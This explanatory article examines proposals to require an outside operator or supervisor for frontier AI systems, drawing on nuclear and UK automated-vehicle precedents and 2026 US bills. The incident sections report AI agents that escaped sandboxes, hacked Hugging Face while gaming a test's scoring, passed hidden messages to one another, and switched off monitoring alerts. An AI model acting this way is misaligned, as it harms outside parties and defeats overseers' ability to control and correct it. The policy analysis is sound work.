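# Requiring an outside operator or supervisor for AI systems their developers cannot run safely

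## What an outside operator or supervisor requirement is

An outside operator or supervisor requirement is a rule that lets a dangerous system run only if an organisation other than its maker operates or oversees it. In most versions, the maker still owns the system and earns money from it, but cannot run it alone. Regulators in nuclear power, water supply, banking and shipping already use similar rules. In artificial intelligence, the rule would apply to a developer, the organisation that builds an AI system and normally runs it, when that developer cannot run the system safely by itself.

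Harbour pilotage is an everyday example of such a requirement. Many ports admit a large ship only with a pilot aboard, a mariner who knows the local channels and directs the ship through them. The shipping company still owns the vessel and pays the pilot's fee, and its crew still works the engines. The rule applies to every ship of that size, however competent its captain, because the port authority wants someone with local knowledge on the bridge.

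No law in force in late 2026 appears to let a regulator impose an outside operator on the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Other industries have precedents, and several American bills contain parts of the idea. Those parts are easily mistaken for the full requirement because some related measures also bring outsiders into contact with a developer's system.

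### Licences, audits, shutdowns and public ownership

A licence permits the developer itself to act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one, like those used in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A developer that meets the safety standards gets the licence and then runs its own system. An outside operator requirement applies when the developer cannot meet those standards alone, or when the regulator would not trust any developer to meet them. A regulator may also combine the two by granting a licence on condition that somebody else operates the system.

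An audit provides outside oversight only while it lasts. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo an independent compliance audit once a year. An annual audit by itself leaves the developer without outside oversight of its system between audits.

A shutdown order can stop an AI system without transferring it to another operator. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a powerful model. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. The European Union's AI Act also leaves the system with the responsible company.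 Article 79, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes it, requires authorities to make that company correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most.

Public ownership changes who takes the profits and losses, while a regulator that only requires an outside operator does not have to buy or seize anything. The boldest precedent for public ownership is the Baruch Plan, a proposal to the United Nations after the Second World War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts that nations would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

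### Five degrees of intervention

Measures that bring in an outsider differ in how much control the developer loses. Asking who can stop the system, who pays whom, and who holds the model weights can help show where a proposal falls. The weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model.

| Who comes in | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the system | Who pays |
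|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who reports | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer pays the assessor |
| Supervisor who watches | Developer | Developer; the supervisor can only raise the alarm | Developer or state pays the supervisor |
| Supervisor with a veto | Developer | Developer or supervisor, each without the other's consent | Developer or state pays the supervisor |
| External operator | Operator, or a secure site under the operator's control | Operator | Developer pays a fee, or the operator keeps a share of revenue |
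| New owner | New owner | New owner | New owner buys the system, unless the state confiscates it, and collects the revenue |

At every degree a regulator may hold a separate power to order a stop. The table shows only what the outsider can do.

An assessor examines and reports on a system or a developer but runs neither, even if it works inside the company for months. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", which Anthropic pays and gives access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic decides how to act on Accenture's findings.

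An outside supervisor watches the system's operation continuously. The FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring this for companies with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending. Each would have to retain a licensed verification body, which could see unredacted records at any time. That body would mainly judge whether the developer's controls were good enough, not watch the system continuously. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, but it could not halt the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, another American proposal, would place a team of federal examiners inside the leading companies, on the model of bank and nuclear oversight. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but the framework does not explicitly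 give them the power to stop anything.

A supervisor with a veto can refuse to allow a single step, such as a public release, or may have the broader power to halt the system at any hour. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. That power is a veto, but it does not itself require anyone to watch a model continuously. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants government to keep the final say even if private firms one day do most of the checking, so that the state can act when those firms fail.

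Still, the holder of a veto can stop a system but cannot repair it, return customers to an older version, or keep a hospital's software working while engineers look for the fault. Those tasks require an external operator, which runs the system day to day and can stop it without asking the developer.

Bringing in an outside operator means transferring the model's weights, or control over them. Unlike a water company's reservoir, weights can be copied when they change hands. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites. Hatz likewise reports that researchers studying nuclear lessons for AI found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights. An outside operator therefore has to be good at security as well as at running models, or work on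 a site where it controls the service but cannot take the weights away.

A new owner acquires all rights over a system, including the right to decide what it is for. Among the American bills, the closest to a change of ownership is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Companies that broke the law could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The forfeiture is a penalty in a bill meant to end superintelligence development, so it is a poor model for keeping a useful system running under better management.

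### What "running" a model involves

Most people know AI models as services that answer questions, but running one involves much more. Some parts of that work would be easier to hand to an outsider than others.

Training produces the model's weights. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data, has it practise tasks and adjusts the weights as it goes. This work depends heavily on the people who designed it, so an outside operator would struggle to take over a training run halfway through. A supervisor could more plausibly work alongside the team and have a say over when a run starts and pauses.

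A developer's staff test a model and use it in their work before any customer sees it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. Some models may never be sold, because the developer uses them to create other products. Toh (2026) therefore argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases the companies had not put internal safeguards in place.

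Serving customers means keeping the model's weights on suitable computers, taking in requests and sending back answers. This is the part most like an ordinary utility and the easiest to hand over to an outside operator. European law already allows for the possibility that the builder and the user of a system may be different organisations. Article 26(5) of the AI Act gives the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, its own duty to monitor the system and to suspend its use if it appears to present a risk.

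Monitoring means watching what users ask for and what the model does in response. An outsider with access to the records can do this, but the records may not be enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. An outside monitor would probably need access to the developer's own researchers.

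Incident response is the action taken when monitoring finds a problem. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to refuse new requests, cut off or restrict users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut the whole model down. The company might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill assigns these tasks to the company, but they would equally describe an outside operator's job.

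So a regulator could transfer customer service, monitoring and incident response to an outside operator while leaving training with the developer. This compromise seems practical, but it has a serious gap because it leaves out the developer's own testing and internal use. The best-known incidents of 2026 began in cybersecurity tests that the developers were running, with no customer involved, so an operator in charge of only the public service would have had no part in them. To cover such cases, the requirement must include testing and internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would. Those orders could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model.

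### Requirements set in advance and requirements imposed after a failure

An advance requirement applies to a whole class of systems, whatever the record of the particular developer. Examples include the harbour pilot and the FRONTIER Act's verification body, which every company above the size threshold would have to retain. Because the rule is known in advance, developers can budget for it and outside firms can train staff. But it burdens careful developers as well as careless ones. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar worry about licences, which they thought justified only for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches looked inadequate.

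After a failure, the regulator acts against one developer. Picture a port that makes a single shipping line take pilots because its captains have run two ships aground. The order now carries a judgement, and the shipping line will want to contest it. Several legal steps that an advance rule can do without become necessary:

- a fitness finding, the formal conclusion of a regulator or court that an organisation can or cannot run a given system safely;
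- a step-in power, which lets the authority take over operation, or appoint someone to do so, without the owner's consent;
- a handover of the running system, with its tools, its records and what the staff know;
- a reassessment, in which the regulator reviews its earlier decision and may tighten, relax or end the conditions.

This is difficult because the authority has to do it all quickly, during an emergency, and the people who understand the system best work for the organisation it has just found unfit. A rule made in advance can reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep records and controls that an outsider could use. The Kill Switch Act would do a little of this by requiring companies to maintain at all times their means of stopping a model, and to preserve its weights and operating records after an order.

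The American emergency powers also differ in their triggers, which do not depend on whether the developer is competent to run the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Kill Switch Act, the trigger is an incident, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A FRONTIER order has to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary might try to use those conditions to bring in an outside operator. But the bill's summary does not mention this use, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

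### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Both leading developers had lost control of their own systems during safety work. A coalition including ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Later that month the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provided for internal and external auditors, but only voluntarily.

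Around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded in October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted frontier models cut off from external networks at first and placed under independent oversight, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

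On 19 November, three members of the U.S. House, two Democrats and a Republican, published the outline of a SAFE AI Act with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December, AP listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting among the leading ideas, but found no consensus on which could become law. All of these proposals would give a government more information about a dangerous system or help it switch one off, but none designates anyone to run the system if its developer cannot.

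## Deciding that a developer cannot run a system safely

Before a regulator can bring in another operator, it has to work out why the current arrangement is unsafe. The developer may lack the skill to run its system safely. It may have the skill but gain too much from neglecting safety. Or the system may be so dangerous that nobody could run it safely. All three problems can lead to the same accident, but they need different remedies.

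An external operator makes the most sense when the developer lacks competence. Suppose a company builds a capable model but employs too few security engineers, so its test environments leak. A better-staffed organisation could run the same model without the leaks, and the developer could resume running it after hiring and training enough people.

Changing the operator helps less when a developer has the staff it needs but its incentives favor taking risks. Suppose the engineers report the leak, and their managers start the test anyway because a rival is about to release a similar model. Fines, liability for damage or a supervisor with a veto would directly affect the managers' decision. An outside operator would help only if its income did not depend on the same release date.

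If nobody can run the system safely, handing it to another operator leaves the danger in place. The regulator then has to stop the system or confine it to uses that somebody can control.

A regulator can start to tell these cases apart by looking at the developer's competitors. If they run similar models without similar accidents, the fault probably lies with the developer, and its internal records may show whether managers knew of the weakness. If every company has the same accidents, the technology is more likely to be the cause, although a whole industry can be careless at once. More than one finding often applies, since a company in a hurry tends to be short of safety staff too.

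### How nuclear regulators judge an operator

Under section 50.57 of its regulations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that an applicant is "technically and financially qualified" before it issues a reactor operating licence, though electric utilities are exempt from the financial part. The same section requires a separate finding that the plant can run without endangering the public, so an unqualified applicant would be refused even if its reactor were sound. The Atomic Energy Act also allows the NRC to ask about an applicant's character, so it can consider honesty separately from skill.

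A licence lasts for decades, so the NRC also needs to notice when an operator gets worse. It has done this since 2000 through its Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, look for failures, and the agency rates each one by its importance to safety, from green for very low through white and yellow to red. Operators also report figures such as unplanned shutdowns, which the agency rates with the same colours. Chapter 0305 of the NRC's inspection manual sets out five columns, and a plant's colours together determine which column it is in.

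| Column | Typical reason | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee response | Everything is green | Routine inspections; the operator fixes its own problems |
| Regulatory response | One or two white ratings | An extra inspection of the causes and the repair |
| Degraded performance | Several white ratings in one area, or one yellow | A broader inspection and meetings with more senior officials |
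| Multiple or repetitive degraded performance | Problems that persist or spread, or one red rating | A large diagnostic inspection, including of safety culture, and possibly a formal order |
| Unacceptable performance | The NRC has lost confidence in the operator | The plant may not run, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke the licence |

Placing a plant in the last column of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) action matrix amounts to finding its operator unfit to run it. The grounds include repeated serious violations and a pattern of managers failing to correct known problems. The NRC normally steps in well before that point. It also has a special oversight process for plants that have shut down with serious problems. It applied that process to Fort Calhoun in Nebraska before the owner hired another company to run the plant.

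A plant can move down the columns even if nobody is hurt. The NRC can issue a yellow rating because a backup pump would have failed in an emergency, even if no emergency occurred. It can rate such a fault because engineers have spent decades estimating how each part of a reactor contributes to the risk of an accident. AI regulators have no comparable estimates for a leaky test environment, so they could copy the NRC's graded responses more easily than its ratings.

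### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. Both ran as agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection.

The agents got out and, according to Anadolu Agency, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's systems. California later stated in a court complaint that about 700 agents carried out the attack over two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). The agents also found ways to send each other messages about weaknesses and successful break-ins, Representative Ted Lieu writes in an opinion article, *AI is already too powerful.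 We need a kill switch before disaster* (2026).

Lieu wrote that the agents were trying to get the answer key to their test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the attack, judged in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the break-in arose from the task they had been given.

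OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). This delay may matter more than the escape when judging a developer's fitness, because a developer can hardly stop a system if it does not know that the system has escaped.

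OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Lieu notes that Meta and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their models entered outside systems during testing.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

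On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Fifteen states had already joined in demanding answers about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta's office had also served the company with an investigative subpoena in the autumn.

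The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its testing and by letting agents into other people's systems. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

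Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though International Business Times UK notes that these were self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator access to critical parts of the company's infrastructure. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

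Bonta's case mixes the possible findings. He faults OpenAI's incentives, blaming a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. His office also calls the testing environment "flawed and exploitable", which could point to a lack of skill. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* summarizes his claim that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had been escaping before the July attack. The difference would matter to a regulator choosing a remedy, because a company that missed the signs might need a better operator to watch its systems, while one that ignored them might need somebody with the power to overrule its managers.

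OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

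That reply is a reasonable defence against the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it does not support letting the company carry on as before. If every leading laboratory has the same problem, a regulator has less reason to replace OpenAI with a competitor and more reason to doubt that anyone can yet run such agents safely. The complaint cites an OpenAI research report that adds to that doubt, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

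California wants injunctions to change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 violations by each of them, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count differently, but the injunctions and the surrender of profits seem likely to affect OpenAI more than the penalties would.

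Neither the Associated Press nor International Business Times UK mentions a request for a monitor, an outsider who reports to the court on whether a company is obeying its orders. A judge could still include one in an injunction if they thought it necessary. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### The triggers that lawmakers and companies have proposed

A trigger is the event or finding that lets an authority act. None of the triggers below is law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late August, according to its page on PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that such measures could win large majorities in both parties. Overriding a presidential veto would still take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

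#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders over the internet or by similar means, and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model in its first year on sale, because the model had no revenue the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could probably close that gap, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

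Besides sabotage of a shutdown instruction and the threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order in two further cases:

- the system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

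Examples of lost control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. Of the four triggers, only the one for deaths and damage requires harm. But none applies to events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

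An order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary could start by ordering the company to suspend particular accounts, and could go as far as ordering a full shutdown. The company would then confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this through audits, operating data or inspections.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

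#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been lobbying for a narrower power. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying Politico's reporting, describes a draft that would let the government block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The article's headline counts only deaths, which would be a much higher bar. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack or a lab losing control of its model.

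An independent evaluator, registered with the Department of Commerce, would periodically examine the laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. If the evaluator saw a chance that one of the listed events was about to happen, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other federal agency could order a laboratory to stop a release.

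Requiring a judge to issue the order makes misuse harder but takes time. The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline but lets the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. The draft from Senate negotiations that Stan describes falls in between, because the government would block the release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

#### California's recommendations

California's proposal comes closest to an assessment of whether a developer can run its system safely. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations he had ordered in September. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the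 use of AI systems to design their own successors.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, to issue an order. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift any shutdown order once the immediate danger had passed.

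The developer would get the first chance to contain its own system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as one for cases in which a company refuses to act. *California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds cases in which the company is unable to act. The distinction is roughly between lacking incentive and lacking competence, and a state that decides a company is unable to act comes close to finding it unfit to run the system. The recommendations prescribe an order to stop in both cases. A regulator with more options might bring in another operator when a company is unable to act.

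Developers would have to prepare for an order by drawing up procedures with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test those procedures, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

### The July incident under each trigger

Most of these rules would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, even though it is the kind of event that made people want them.

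| Rule | What it requires | July incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, harm trigger | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, outside structured testing | Not met on the reported facts |
| AI Kill Switch Act, other triggers | Sabotage, concealment or loss of control, outside structured testing | Probably not met |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | Doubtful |
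| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control, with a developer that cannot or will not act | Partly met |
| California's present reporting law | Deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently not met |

The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing might have kept it from applying to the incident. Anadolu Agency concluded that the incident was a warning about future systems and would not necessarily have activated the law. The Secretary could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not one. OpenAI could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

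Even without the exclusion, a court might hesitate to apply the loss-of-control trigger, which depends on whether the system pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI intended its agents to do well on the test, though not by the method they used. The concealment trigger might fit better, since Tom's Hardware reports that agents left each other messages on defunct web pages and old wikis. Congress could remove much of the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

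Anthropic's draft covers harm that a model might cause in the future, so it could apply even though the harm in July was small. An evaluator could argue that a model able to break out and hack a large company might one day cause $1 billion in damage. A judge might then block the release of the more advanced model. That order would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model carried it out without being released.

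Under California's recommendations, 700 agents acting unchecked for two and a half days would be good evidence that humans had lost control. OpenAI was also unable to contain the agents during the attack, because it did not know what they were doing. But the state would not have known either, and by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, the attack was over and the company was promising repairs. Officials would therefore have struggled to show that OpenAI could not or would not act.

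Faster reporting would have made little difference to the attack, which lasted about 60 hours. Anthropic's evaluator would have 72 hours to send a warning, while the Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days after they become aware of an incident. California's experts want to cut the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours, or to 24 hours when catastrophe is imminent. None of these deadlines helps if the developer has not noticed the problem. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of tighter rules want to lower the threshold in California's current law, SB 53, so that it covers hackings like this one.

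The NRC's approach would have caught more. Inspectors could have marked down the leaky sandbox before any attack, and the failure to notice the escape would have counted as a separate fault. More than 80 losses of control would look like the pattern of uncorrected problems that moves a nuclear plant towards the last column. The AI triggers mostly depend on whether one event was bad enough to justify stopping a model, but a regulator would need the longer record to decide whether OpenAI should keep running its own tests.

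### The case against emergency powers

Critics of the Kill Switch Act doubt that it would work and worry about how officials might use it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called a mandated kill switch "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, particularly when applied to a technology that carries information. Congress considered an emergency switch for the internet in 2010 and dropped the idea, partly out of concern for free speech.

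The bill's text partly supports this worry. Only the trigger for deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm, so a minor case of concealment could in principle justify an order. Unlike a final order under the FRONTIER Act, the order has no expiry date. The duty to act proportionately and the right to go to court are real protections, but a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled.

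Lieu answers that the federal government already uses such power without proper rules. After officials concluded that the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that led to the models going offline. Lieu complains that the government had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would start with restrictions on a system and allow a shutdown only as a last resort.

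This is a good argument for writing the rules down in advance. It is a weaker answer to the fear of misuse, because the Kill Switch Act would leave the export control power in place and add a second power. Anthropic's draft addresses that fear better, because it would take the decision away from officials and prevent other agencies from stopping a release.

Thierer also expects a federal standard to become a low one. He argues that companies would meet the "lowest common denominator" and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The July incident partly supports his argument. The Act would require a company to be able to switch its model off, and a company could meet that requirement even if its sandbox failed to contain the model and its staff missed the alarms. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all let models into other people's systems when no such standard existed,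 so competition on safety had not produced reliable containment either. The department could use the Act's yearly rule updates to require more.

The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That timing does not fit another charge against the bill, that it was a knee-jerk reaction to one accident.

The doubts about whether the switch would work are harder to dismiss. Thierer thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and American law does not govern Chinese systems. According to Al Bayan, California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for risk managers, asks whether anyone would recognise the evidence that justifies an order and whether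 anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. A regulator could find out by rehearsing an incident with each developer. The rehearsal would also show whether the developer's staff know how to stop their own system, which is one of the things a fitness finding has to establish.

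## Qualified operators as a condition of approval: automated vehicles and restricted medicines

Under some laws, regulators approve a dangerous product only on condition that qualified people will operate or supervise it. Britain and Germany have such rules for driverless vehicles, and the United States has them for a small number of medicines.

The rules differ in how far they exclude a product's maker from administering or operating it. A drug company must leave the injection of certain medicines to clinics, but under British law a company that develops driverless cars may run them itself if it qualifies.

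### Who does what under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A car that is safe only because a person is watching the road therefore fails the test.

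The result can vary by location. A car might pass on a motorway but fail in central London, where cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians share a maze of medieval streets (The Irish Times, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets*, 2026). Each authorisation has to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes.

#### The authorised self-driving entity

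Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an authorised self-driving entity, an organisation that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The company that built the driving system is the obvious candidate, though the Act does not require it to take the role. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. Its name goes on a public register.

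After approval, the entity must make sure the vehicle still passes the self-driving test when its software is updated or traffic rules change, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes. The entity must also appoint a manager responsible for the information it gives regulators, according to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The notes add that the Act created criminal offences for hiding or misrepresenting safety information because the Law Commissions, which review the law for government, had found gaps in existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter.

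#### The licensed operator

Some self-driving features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over when the car signals them to. That person must be awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, but is not responsible for how the car drives while the feature is on.

Other features work without such a person, so a car can travel empty or with passengers who cannot drive. Under the Act, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" takes on the remaining human duties, including general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The explanatory notes compare the job to running a bus company, because the operator has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* adds dealing with breakdowns. Inspectors would be able to visit remote operation centres, so the drafters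 evidently expected much of this work to happen away from the vehicle.

Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* uses an example to show where the operator's work begins. An automated lorry returns to its depot in winter with road dirt covering a forward-facing sensor. Nobody checks the sensor before the next trip at 5 a.m., and the lorry fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would examine the driving system, but would probably also ask why anyone had let the lorry leave with a dirty sensor.

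The self-driving entity would also have to explain its part in the crash. Under the government's draft safety principles, summarised in the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, a vehicle should recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. A well-designed lorry should not have driven itself with a blocked sensor. Both organisations would have had a chance to prevent the crash.

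#### One company in both roles

That second chance is weaker if the same company holds both roles. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) accepts that some organisations might be both self-driving entity and operator, and promises an integrated scheme for them.

There are good reasons for this, since a developer knows the weaknesses of its own software and its engineers can hear about a fault without waiting for another company to report it. But the people who decide whether the lorry leaves at 5 a.m. then answer to the same managers as the people who sell the driving system. When the roles are separate, the Act offers some help because regulations can require each body to share information with the authorities and with private businesses such as manufacturers and insurers.

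Britain seems likely to have both arrangements, judging by the companies now working in London. Wayve, a British start-up, makes the driving system for cars that passengers order through Uber. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, plans to offer rides through its own app, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*.

The British Act is therefore a precedent for requiring a competent operator for AI systems, but not for requiring one from outside the developer. A regulator that wanted the two to be separate would have to add that requirement.

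### How far the British scheme has got

Most of the scheme is still on paper.

| Approval | What it covers | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle authorisation | How the vehicle drives | Unavailable until Parliament approves the safety principles |
| Operator licence | Oversight of journeys with no user-in-charge | More consultation due around the turn of the year |
| Automated passenger service permit | Carrying passengers without a driver | Available, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it |
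| Private hire licence | Ordinary minicab work | In use by Wayve and Uber, with a person at the wheel |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Its draft, published in June 2026, sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than setting numerical targets. In mid-October the Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses and put a final version to Parliament, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the technology trade association techUK.

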